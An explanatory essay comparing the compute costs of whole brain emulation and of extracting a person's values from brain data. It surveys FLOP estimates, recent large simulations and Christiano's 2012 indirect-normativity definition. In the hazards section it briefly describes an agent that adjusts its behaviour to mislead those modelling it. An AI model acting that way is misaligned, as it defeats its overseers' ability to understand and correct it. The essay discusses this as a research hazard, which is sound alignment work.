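# Whether extracting human values from brain data requires more compute than emulating the brain

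## What is being compared

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain, at a chosen level of detail, and so behaves as that brain would. Value extraction uses data about a person to produce a usable account of what that person values or would value on reflection. Nobody can yet do either for a human.

Value extraction and brain emulation are both relevant to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue goals that people would approve of. Some value-specification schemes, which are proposals for stating precisely what an AI should aim at, define the right goals by reference to a human brain. One way is to run an emulation of someone and let the emulated person deliberate about what the AI should do. Another is to infer the person's values from brain recordings or behaviour and build the result into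 the AI. If one approach needs far more computation than the other, that affects which could become available first.

"Emulation" has a fairly settled meaning. "Values" does not, and people who talk about the "cost" of either often have different things in mind.

### Whole brain emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the basic plan, which is to scan a particular brain in fine detail and then build software from the scan that is faithful enough to act as the original would. The scan supplies the connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another). Equations describe how each neuron responds to its inputs. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares each digital neuron to a formula with adjustable parameters, such as the strength of a synapse or the time the cell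 takes to recover after firing. Even a simple neuron has between 100 and 10,000 parameters. The computer has to update the formulas for all the neurons together, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

How much detail the model needs is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions inside molecules. Most of the experts they informally polled at a 2007 workshop expected a level in the middle to be enough, in the range from a network of spiking neurons to a model that also tracks ion channels and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Each finer level requires much more computing power.

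Sandberg and Bostrom also drew the line between an emulation and a simulation. Suppose a brain has state x(t) at time t, receives input I and produces output O, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own state and its own update rule F, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same as the brain's own rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that it goes through the same internal steps. Sandberg and Bostrom relax this requirement in practice, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically and no copy of a chaotic system matches the original for long. They accept an emulation that drifts from the original, provided it stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

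A surrogate model predicts a person's responses or brain activity without reproducing the underlying neural mechanism, and it needs less compute than an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

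Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules that govern them could be enough to run an emulation, even if no one knew how the parts produce intelligence. They add that builders would still need some understanding to decide which data matter. Schons expects the first emulations to pool data from many individuals. A generic brain of this kind would not hold any actual person's memories or commitments, so it may not reveal a particular person's values.

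### Four things "values" could mean

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described what values are. In 82% of them, preferences stood in for values. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, had already complained that no proposal for a value-learning AI satisfactorily defined the values it was supposed to learn. Four candidate definitions of values matter most for comparing compute requirements. Maria, who has resolved to eat less sugar and passes a bowl of chocolates in her office every afternoon, will serve as an example.

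A person's choice at a given moment is evidence of a *momentary preference*, and a camera is enough to record it. But momentary preferences do not last. In the experiment reported in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, participants chose between pairs of snacks, and some pairs appeared twice in a session. The more trials separated the two appearances, the less likely participants were to choose the same snack again. A choice may also not reflect what someone wants at the time. Sotala cites a task in which children point at one of two trays and receive the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule. They get fewer treats as a result, but it would be odd to conclude that they prefer this.

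Another approach is to measure the brain's reward signals directly. The best-studied of these comes from midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine. According to Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, these neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted. They fire more when the reward is better than predicted, fire less when it is worse, and do not respond when it is exactly as predicted. So if Maria's chocolate tastes just as she expected, her dopamine neurons will not respond to it, however much she enjoys it.

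The dopamine signal follows subjective worth quite closely in some settings. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) had monkeys bid for juice. The monkeys' bids for identical amounts varied from trial to trial, and their dopamine responses rose and fell with the bids. Other experiments make it hard to treat dopamine as a pure readout of value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value to the animal. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) found in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* that rewards strongly influenced mice's later choices, but that switching dopamine neurons on or off at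 the moment of the outcome did not.

There is also more than one signal to choose from. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, separates "wanting", a pull that is triggered by cues and depends on dopamine, from "liking", which is the pleasure. Liking depends on a few small patches of tissue, each about a cubic millimetre in a rat and perhaps a cubic centimetre in a person. Both can differ from considered, goal-directed desire. Maria may feel a strong pull when she sees the bowl, get little pleasure from the chocolate, and wish throughout that she had walked past. Even with a perfect measurement of all three, someone would still have to decide which of them counts as her values.

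A *stable disposition to choose* is a pattern that holds across many afternoons and extends to situations Maria has never faced, such as a week of illness or an office where the bowl holds fruit. Researchers look for something close to this when they use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its observed behaviour. Some dispositions seem to persist. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* studies people's broad life values because these typically change only over years. Inferring a disposition from a handful of choices is harder. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* of measures of risk preference compares questions about how inclined people are to take risks in general with tasks in which they make risky choices. Reliability, the share of the differences between people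 that is not random error, averaged 0.61 for the questions and 0.25 for the tasks.

Finally, there is *what Maria would endorse after long reflection*. She might stand by her resolution, or she might decide that it came from vanity and that sharing chocolate with her colleagues matters more to her than she had admitted. Nobody can record this reflection, because it has not happened. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) discusses a similar idea, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed. He points out that finding them means applying a corrective filter to what one observes, so the method is no longer purely empirical. The answer also may not exist in advance. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people rarely have ready-made preferences in new contexts and instead form them by reflecting. *Beyond Preferences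 in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, which makes preferences evidence about values but a poor final target.

These targets differ greatly in difficulty. A button press can record a momentary preference. Measuring reward signals requires instruments in the right part of the brain, and inferring dispositions requires many observations and a model that generalises beyond them. Determining what a person would endorse on reflection seems to require either a person (or an emulated one) to do the thinking, or some way of predicting where the thinking would end. Two people who say that extraction takes little compute and that it takes a prohibitive amount may therefore both be right, if the first means a momentary preference for chocolate and the second means the outcome of a thousand years of thought.

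### Four costs

"Compute required" can also mean several things. *Running compute* is the compute needed to run a finished emulation, excluding everything that went into building it.

*Fitting compute* is the total compute for all the model runs used in fitting, which is part of the building stage. Schons describes model fitting as adjusting the numbers in the neuron equations until the digital neurons behave like the ones in the laboratory. This is a form of model inversion, which means working backwards from recorded data to the model or parameters that produced them. Fitting usually takes many runs, with an adjustment after each.

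A well-fitted model of a brain does not include a list of the person's values. Producing that list takes additional compute, called *readout compute*. An investigator might question the emulated person, test it in thousands of situations, or search its internal states for whatever encodes value. Readout compute could be large even when the emulation runs perfectly, because an emulation can work without anyone understanding it.

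The remaining task, *writing down a definition*, takes almost no compute. Anyone can write "the 10^100th digit of pi" in a few seconds, and the phrase picks out exactly one digit, though no computer could ever calculate it by working through the digits one at a time. Some schemes for specifying values work the same way. Indirect normativity specifies an AI's goals by describing a procedure that would find the right values, instead of listing the values. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a proposal of this kind in 2012. The procedure need not ever be carried out, however much compute it would take, but an AI that acts on the definition would still need a feasible way to estimate the result.

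Units cause trouble too. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of them done per second. Authors usually give running costs as a rate, in FLOP/s, and fitting costs as a total, in FLOP. Asking which is larger is like asking whether 100 kilometres an hour is more than 300 kilometres. The comparison makes sense only after someone fixes how long the emulation is to run:

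total FLOP = FLOP per simulated second × number of simulated seconds.

Whether extraction takes more compute than emulation can depend on how much time is emulated. Schons's rough figure for a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons is 10^19 FLOP/s. At that rate, emulating one year takes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and emulating a thousand years takes about 3 × 10^29. A fitting procedure that ran the same model through one hour of recorded activity a million times (a number invented for illustration) would take 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP. That is over a hundred times the compute needed to emulate a year of life, but about a ninth of the compute needed to emulate a thousand years of reflection.

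The seconds in the formula are seconds of the brain's time, not the computer's. Schons reports that in 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a simplified model with 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of biological time, at 1/120th of natural speed. At that speed, five minutes take ten hours. A slower machine performs fewer operations per second, but the total number of operations is the same.

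### What the data can show

Emulation and extraction both start from data, and kinds of data differ in what they could reveal even with unlimited computing power. The table's entries on brain data follow Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Data | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Connectome scan | The wiring of a brain, neuron by neuron, after death | How the cells behave; electron microscopes pick up little of the molecular detail that governs this |
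| Single-neuron recordings | When particular cells fire in a living brain | Every cell beyond the reach of the electrode or microscope |
| fMRI and EEG (brain scanning and scalp electrodes) | Coarse activity across the whole brain, without surgery | Individual neurons and single spikes |
| Choices | Which option a person took in situations that arose | The reasons, and situations that never arose |
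| Text | Style, stated opinions, memories the author mentioned | The brain state that produced the words |

No method has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once at the level of single cells and single spikes, and in humans such recordings cover only tiny volumes during clinical procedures. More coverage would help, but even unlimited data might not single out one answer among the candidates, a problem known as identifiability. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passively recording neurons often fails to fix a model's parameters, so they want experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure what changes. Data on choices have the same problem. Gabriel notes that any given behaviour is optimal for a large set of different goals. Maria's choice of chocolate, for example, could come from a love of sugar, a wish to be sociable, or a wish to put off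 a dull report.

People who have compared the two give three main answers. Some think extraction takes more compute than emulation, because inferring a model of someone's mind from data means running candidate models a great many times. Others think it takes less, because a surrogate model could capture what a person values without reproducing every neuron. A third group thinks that neither the available data nor the present meaning of "values" determines a single result for a computer to find, so compute is not the obstacle.

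## How much compute it takes to run a human brain emulation

All three answers compare value extraction with the compute needed to run a human brain emulation. Published estimates of that compute range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, mostly because it is still unknown how much biological detail a model needs.

### Counting operations

Researchers usually build an estimate by counting the brain's parts and multiplying. A simulation moves forward in small steps of simulated time. In the plainest design, the computer updates every neuron and every synapse at every step, so

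FLOP/s = (neurons × steps per second × operations per neuron update) + (synapses × steps per second × operations per synapse update).

The worked examples assume 86 billion neurons, 170 trillion synapses (about 2,000 per neuron) and time steps of 0.1 milliseconds (10,000 per second). The synapse count is the least certain of these numbers. Modellers have used values from under 50 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

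The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the neuron models that take the least compute. It is a point neuron, meaning it has no shape or branches. Incoming signals raise its voltage, which gradually leaks away, and the neuron fires and resets if the voltage reaches a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The higher figure is based on 4 operations per step and comes to 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s for all the neurons. The synapses need far more. If one update of a simple synapse takes 6 operations (an assumption for illustration), updating all of them 10,000 times a second takes 10^19 FLOP/s, which is also Schons's rough figure for a brain made of the simplest neurons.

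A more realistic neuron model uses the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which describe the sodium and potassium currents that produce a spike. Zanichelli and colleagues' "moderately complex" scenario divides each neuron into five compartments, each modeled with these equations, so that a branch can have a different voltage from the cell body. At about 700 operations per compartment per millisecond, one neuron needs 3.5 × 10^6 FLOP/s, and 86 billion neurons need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

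The synapses in this scenario follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which a synapse has a supply of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers. One step takes about 8 operations per synapse. Neurons and synapses together take 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and the synapses account for 98% of it. Using the better neurons instead of the crude ones therefore barely changes the total, even though they take almost ninety times as much compute.

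Most synapse updates are unnecessary. If neurons fire between one and five times a second, a synapse receives no spike in more than 99.9% of the steps, and its state decays along a known curve during those steps. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating how far its state has decayed since the last update. This takes about 100 operations per spike. At one spike per second, the synapses need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1/800 of the previous estimate.

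The total falls by less because Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously, so the computer still has to update them at every step. The table shows the results before overheads. Its results for point neurons with event-driven synapses are based on synapses of fixed strength, which need only about 2 operations per spike.

| Model | Neurons (FLOP/s) | Synapses (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
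| Point neurons, every synapse at every step | 3 × 10^15 | 1 × 10^19 | 1 × 10^19 |
| Point neurons, active synapses only | 3 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^15 |
| Five-compartment neurons, every synapse at every step | 3 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Five-compartment neurons, active synapses only | 3 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^17 |

A real machine would also have to look up each spike's targets and send spikes between chips, so 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s is a more sensible range for the last row. That range may still be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that in large, densely connected networks with many spikes, managing events could cancel the savings. Sandberg and Bostrom went further in 2008, judging the two designs about equally fast. They reasoned that a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so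 recalculating it at each arrival takes no less compute than recalculating it at each step. This is a good argument about neurons, but it doesn't apply to a hybrid that updates neurons at each step and synapses only when spikes arrive.

### Where the range of 10^15 to 10^30 comes from

Sandberg and Bostrom did the same kind of multiplication for most of their eleven levels of detail. At the low end, a model that lumps neurons into 100 million populations needs 10^15 FLOP/s. They give 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, although their own inputs (10^15 connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 steps per second) multiply to 10^19.

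Their next level, electrophysiology, needs 10^22 FLOP/s. It models the same sort of physics as the five-compartment scenario, but with about 10,000 compartments per neuron. Adding the chemistry inside the cell raises this to 10^25 for small molecules and 10^26 for proteins. The top of the usual range, 10^30, is for a model that also tracks where groups of proteins are and what state they are in, a million times a second. The range excludes simulating single molecules, which would take 10^43.

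Sandberg and Bostrom called the inputs to these estimates "quite debatable", and the figures are best read as showing how much each assumption matters. The experts they polled mostly favoured the middle levels, so the relevant part of the range is roughly 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, which still spans a factor of ten million.

People often quote a much lower number, 10^15 FLOP/s, from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, including estimating the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from artificial systems that match one brain region's function, and using the brain's energy budget to set an upper limit. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21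 FLOP/s is required.

Carlsmith estimated how much compute it takes to match human abilities given the right software, not how much it takes to emulate a person. A program could write, plan and do arithmetic as well as Maria without containing her memories or her resolution about sugar. Still, his estimate suggests that an emulation may include far more biological detail than thinking requires. If so, someone might eventually compress an emulation a great deal, but nobody knows whether the compressed version would keep the person's values.

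### The largest simulations so far

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) describes the largest recent simulation, from September 2026. The model has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and ran on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen at a sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That rate is per second of computer time, and the paper does not say how much brain time the run covered, so the figure can't be compared directly with the estimates above.

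The run used about 1% of the nodes' peak speed of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Brain simulations are hard to run efficiently on supercomputers because they send huge numbers of tiny messages. Messages carrying spikes averaged 357 bytes, while network links typically need packets of several thousand bytes to reach full speed.

CerebroSim has the neuron count of a human brain but not the wiring of any particular one. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each small block of tissue and how likely any two blocks were to be connected. They drew the individual connections at random, so the simulation can save a lot of memory by storing the random seed and regenerating a neuron's synapses whenever it fires. In a test on 0.78% of the brain, this method and a compressed index together cut memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation couldn't use the method, because a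 person's synapses came from that person's life and no seed will reproduce them. Sandberg and Bostrom had made the same objection to a 2005 simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which was larger than CerebroSim, with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 regenerated synapses. It ran on 27 processors and took 50 days to simulate one second.

The best speed figures at human scale come from the Fudan University model that Schons mentions. Lu, Du and colleagues (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022) built it from point neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses and ran it on 14,012 GPUs. One simulated second took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second.

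Lu and colleagues report that in their simulation, signals arrive with no delay, synapses do not learn, and a neuron has at most about 1,000 inputs, while a real one may have 10,000. They also used time steps of one millisecond, which produced voltage errors of around 5% over one simulated second compared with much finer steps. These errors tend to grow in longer runs.

Other groups have run or projected simulations nearly as large. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran networks on up to 1,024 GPUs and projected that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute, exhibited a simulation of about 86 billion neurons at Expo 2025 in Osaka.

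In a smaller but more detailed run in 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese collaborators simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation had almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), whose researcher Tadashi Yamazaki co-led the project. It modeled each neuron as a tree of interacting compartments. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated performance of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the run. That is under 2% of Fugaku's capacity, which GeekWire (2025) puts at more than 400 petaflops (4 × 10^17 FLOP/s). One second of mouse time took about 32 seconds to simulate, according to a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

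These figures allow a rough check on the estimates for humans. If the speed and the performance describe the same run, simulating one second of mouse cortex took about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP. Scaling up by the number of synapses or neurons gives roughly 1 to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain, which is around a hundred times the five-compartment estimate and about a tenth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for electrophysiology. The speed comes from a blog post, and the scaling assumes that compute grows in proportion to size, so the result could easily be off by several times. Still, it is the nearest thing to a measurement of the compute needed to simulate detailed neurons, and it suggests that 10^18 FLOP/s is enough only if fairly simple neuron models will do.

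### Memory and speed

Lu and Zeng (2023) found in *Digital Twin Brain* that communication and memory access limit human-scale simulation more than arithmetic does. The numbers for an emulation suggest the same limits.

The computer has to keep the state of every synapse in fast memory. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). Sandberg and Bostrom, who assumed more synapses, estimated 8 petabytes for a spiking network. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 2.7 petabytes would fill about 34,000 of them. Adding the variables needed for learning would roughly double the memory, though storing some numbers at lower precision could bring the total down to about 3.5 petabytes, or 44,000 chips. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce it to 1 petabyte, or 12,000 chips, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain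 model would still work after that.

A reasonable estimate for one emulation is therefore 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. The arithmetic alone would need fewer in most cases. An H100 achieves about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s on the ordinary calculations that brain models use, so 4,500 chips could supply 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 15,000 could supply 10^18.

Moving the data is harder still if the computer updates every synapse at every step. The computer would have to read 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10^12, so this would take about nine million chips, which makes event-driven synapses close to essential.

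Hardware trends don't help brain emulation much. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has improved about threefold, the speed of reading memory 1.6-fold, and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. The American supercomputer El Capitan has about 42,000 times the processing power of Japan's 2004 Earth Simulator, but only 540 times its memory.

Hardware also limits how fast an emulation could think. All the chips have to finish one time step and exchange spikes before they start the next, and in real time they have 100 microseconds per step. At a hundred times real time they would have 1 microsecond, less than the 1.07 microseconds a single hop across LineShine's network takes. On a cluster of 20,000 H100s, arithmetic sets a tighter limit, because each chip would need about 11 microseconds per step to update its 4.3 million five-compartment neurons,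 even at reduced precision. Such a cluster looks too slow for ten times human speed, but five times looks possible, which means a thousand years of reflection would take 200 years.

### What frozen synapses leave out

CerebroSim, the Fudan model and the models in both of Zanichelli and colleagues' scenarios cannot learn. The Tsodyks-Markram synapse changes with use, but the changes fade within seconds. Lasting memories depend on slower processes that these models leave out, which strengthen or weaken synapses over minutes and hours, and add or remove them over days and weeks.

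Freezing the synapses matters a great deal if the purpose is to find out what someone values. An emulation of Maria with frozen synapses might remember her resolution to eat less sugar, because old memories are part of the wiring, and she could perhaps say what she thinks of it now. But she couldn't spend a month reconsidering it, because whatever she concluded on Monday would be lost by Tuesday. Such an emulation could at best report momentary preferences and some stable dispositions, and it could not carry out the long reflection that some value-specification schemes require.

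Adding learning would not greatly increase the compute needed to run the emulation. A rule that adjusts a synapse only when spikes arrive, at about 100 operations per spike, adds 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Rules that follow the calcium level inside each synapse need more compute and might multiply the total by two to five. The main difficulty is that nobody knows the right rules. Feng and colleagues left learning out because there is too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. Setting these parameters is part of the wider problem of fitting a model to data.

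Mistakes in these rules could be hard to spot. Hormones, antidepressants and lack of sleep all affect how people learn and feel, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might talk sensibly at first and then slowly develop different priorities. Zanichelli and colleagues' scenarios also omit neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that adjust the activity of many neurons at once. A model built to either scenario would therefore lack the dopamine reward signals that some researchers treat as evidence of value.

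### One simulated year and one training run

The table below compares the total compute for one simulated year (about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds), under each estimate, with the compute used to train a frontier AI model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train.

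| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s | FLOP for one simulated year | Relative to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching human task performance (Carlsmith) | 10^15 | 3 × 10^22 | About 1/3,000 |
| Five-compartment neurons, active synapses only, with overheads | 10^18 | 3 × 10^25 | About a third |
| Five-compartment neurons, every synapse at every step | 1.4 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^26 | About 4 times |
| Detailed neurons, scaled up from the mouse cortex | 10^21 | 3 × 10^28 | About 300 times |

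In the middle two rows, emulating one person for a year takes roughly as much compute as training a leading AI model. Emulating a thousand years of reflection at 10^18 FLOP/s would take 3 × 10^28 FLOP, as much as more than 300 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

Counting operations understates how much hardware an emulation would need. AI training consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, for which an H100 has special circuits that reach about 10^15 FLOP/s. Brain models can't use those circuits because their connections are too sparse and irregular. Assuming training runs at 40% of peak speed, 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 8,000 H100s for a year. Running an emulation in real time for a year would occupy 10,000 to 40,000, mainly to hold its synapses in memory. Renting those chips for the year at $2 per chip per hour would cost $175 million to $700 million.

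## The view that extraction costs more than emulation

The argument that extraction takes more compute than emulation goes back to a 2012 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Paul Christiano had published a formal definition of a goal for an AI that depended on a mathematical model of one person's brain. A commenter objected that the AI would first have to work out this model from raw brain data, and doubted that it could, even with a hundred times the compute that an ordinary emulation needs.

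In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claimed that his proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not claim to have solved the problem of controlling AI. In the discussion he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition at least gives critics something concrete to object to.

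### The definition

The definition has three parts, called H, T and U.

H is a mathematical description of a particular person, for example Maria. Nobody can write down such a description neuron by neuron, so Christiano defined it indirectly. Researchers record data from Maria's brain with a scanner, and H is the simplest model that explains the recordings. "Simplest" has a technical meaning here, which is that the model takes the fewest bits to write as a computer program. Brain recordings are noisy, so a model can only give them a probability. One way to state the rule is to choose the model M that makes this sum as small as possible:

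length(M) + log₂(1 / P(D | M)),

where D is the recorded data and P(D | M) is the probability of the data according to the model. The first term penalises complicated models. The second penalises models that make the data improbable. Minimising the sum gives the same result as picking the most probable model under a "universal prior", which halves a program's starting probability for every extra bit of length.

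Christiano thought that about 10^10 bits, a little over a gigabyte, might be enough to specify a brain. The estimate starts from roughly 10^9 bits of genetic information for a newborn and leaves room for what the person has learned since. Ten days earlier, Anders Sandberg, co-author of *Whole Brain Emulation*, had reached a far higher number in *How many persons can there be* (2012) by counting the ways to connect 10^11 neurons through 10^15 synapses. He found that singling out one person takes about 2 × 10^16 bits, two million times Christiano's figure, even if brains that share 90% of their connections count as the same person. Much of the gap arises because Sandberg treats every wiring pattern as equally likely. A fairly short program might generate most of the pattern from genes and experience, but nobody knows how short it could be.

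T is an idealised computer with unlimited speed and memory. It is easy to specify, for example as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) or as a version of the programming language Python with no memory limit. The definition describes a hypothetical situation in which Maria can use a terminal connected to T for as long as she likes. Christiano expected that someone in her position would begin by making a pleasant place to live and finding company. She could run copies of herself, emulate other people, or simulate whole worlds like Earth and look for colleagues there. Together they would work out what the AI should do.

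Maria might accidentally start a program that never ends, and then the process would never return anything. A rule that stops any program after a million years would catch such mistakes, but Christiano wanted her to be able to run computations of any length eventually, and no fixed time limit allows that.

U is the single number that Maria and her colleagues output when they finish, and the AI's goal is to make it as high as possible. The calculation is fixed, but its result can still depend on what the AI does, because Maria has unlimited compute and can simulate the real world, including the AI, and score the AI's behaviour there. In the same way, an exam mark depends on the student's answers even though the examiner fixed the marking rules beforehand.

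### What it would take to calculate U

Writing all this down takes a few pages of mathematics and a gigabyte of data. Calculating U is another matter.

The most direct way to find H is to list every possible program up to some length, run each one, and keep the one with the best score. If H is 10^10 bits long, the list contains about 2^(10^10) programs, a number with three billion digits. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had tested a trillion programs a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested about 4 × 10^109. That would cover programs of up to about 360 bits, the length of 45 characters of text.

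Some of the programs on the list never stop running, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so H is not computable even in principle unless the rule caps how long each candidate may run. T comes after H, and its compute depends on what Maria decides to run, with no upper limit.

Improving a rough model in small steps takes far fewer runs than brute force, though, and nobody suggested that a real AI would use brute force.

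### The simplest program might not be a person

A complete search could also find the wrong thing. Christiano described several ways this could happen in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), four months before he published his own definition.

Suppose the universe follows deterministic laws that fit in a short program. Then the shortest program that exactly reproduces Maria's brain recordings may consist of the laws of physics, the universe's starting state, and directions for locating the scanner. If the laws and starting state took a million bits and the directions a thousand (invented numbers), this program would be about ten thousand times shorter than a 10^10-bit model of Maria. But it would model the whole universe without marking a boundary between Maria and her surroundings, so there would be no obvious place to connect her to T. Running it would also mean simulating the universe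 up to the day of the scan, which takes vastly more compute than emulating a brain.

Another hazard is that someone with far more computing power could be simulating the person. They could predict the experiment that defines H and alter the person's surroundings to control its results, without the person noticing. Christiano also considered an agent that realises others are trying to model it and adjusts its behaviour to influence the resulting model. He thought a different measure of complexity might fix one or another of these problems but saw no ready solution to all of them.

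An obvious fix is to penalise programs for running time as well as length, which would rule out the program that simulates the universe. But the penalty would have to be mild enough to allow a brain model that may need 10^18 FLOP/s, and it would not stop an agent from deliberately misleading its modellers.

A critic of a similar idea objected that real neurons are noisy, so even a perfect model of Maria's brain would give her exact recordings a low probability. A network with the recordings wired into it would match them much better but would be useless for predicting anything else. The formula above mostly solves this problem, because wiring in a million bits of noise makes the program about a million bits longer, which cancels the gain. A search that rewarded only fit to the data would still have the problem.

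Because of the first of these hazards, more compute could make the answer worse unless someone had already repaired the definition. Only an extremely powerful search could find a program that simulates the universe, and a search limited to adjusting models of neurons never would.

### The objection

Christiano did not expect an AI to calculate U, but he argued that it could still hold well-founded beliefs about U. People can't calculate U either, yet they can be fairly sure that Maria, after long reflection, would give a low score to an AI that tortures humans. If the AI can do any reasoning that people can, it will reach the same conclusion and avoid torture.

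The commenter, apparently the cryptographer Wei Dai, thought this skipped a step. People can predict Maria because they already have a good working model of human beings, whereas the AI would have to form a usable one from the definition and a gigabyte of brain data. The commenter found it implausible that the AI could do this with the compute it would probably start with, estimated in the comment as "within a couple orders of magnitude" of what a standard emulation needs. The commenter gave no calculation, described the claim as an intuition, and admitted to having no strong argument for it.

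The intuition that extraction takes more compute than emulation is sensible, because the two may start from different data. The builders of an ordinary emulation already have the wiring from a connectome scan. Scans of living people, such as fMRI, show only coarse activity, so an AI with no other data would have to guess the wiring and test each guess by running the model and comparing its output with the recordings. If the model is as detailed as an emulation, each test takes as much compute as running an emulation for the same length of time.

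If running an emulation takes 10^18 FLOP/s, an AI with a hundred times that much compute could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Testing one candidate against an hour of recordings takes 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, so the AI could run nearly 900,000 tests. The objection therefore amounts to the claim that finding a usable H takes more than about a million hour-long tests. A brute-force search would need far more than that. Nobody in the discussion tried to estimate how many a good fitting method would need, which is an empirical question.

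The bet also assumes that the data are coarse. If researchers gave the AI a complete connectome and recordings of how the cells behave, much of the search would be unnecessary, and the gap between extraction and emulation would shrink. The bet further assumes that a usable model of Maria has to be about as detailed as an emulation, but a less detailed surrogate model could take much less compute to test.

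Mitchell Porter (2012), in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, made the related complaint that schemes like Christiano's rely on two imaginary functions. One turns data about a researcher into a working causal model, and the other uses that model to solve the problem. The first hides all the difficult neuroscience, and the second hides all the difficult philosophy. He joked, without meaning the number as an estimate, that the AI would eventually report that it needed a processor 10^9 times more powerful, which its designers could have worked out for themselves. Porter proposed studying directly how humans make decisions, then idealising that decision procedure by its own standards. That approach might not require a full model of any individual.

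### Reasoning about the answer without computing it

Supporters of the scheme replied that an AI can pursue the output of a program without running it, because it only needs to estimate what the output would be. One of them, replying to Porter, wrote that a probabilistic answer would be enough and shouldn't take much computing power. People can make decent guesses about what they will think tomorrow, so a powerful AI should be able to as well.

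This is a good reply to the claim that the AI must simulate Maria for a thousand years. It is less convincing against the objection about models, because people guess what they will think tomorrow from knowledge of themselves that the AI does not start with.

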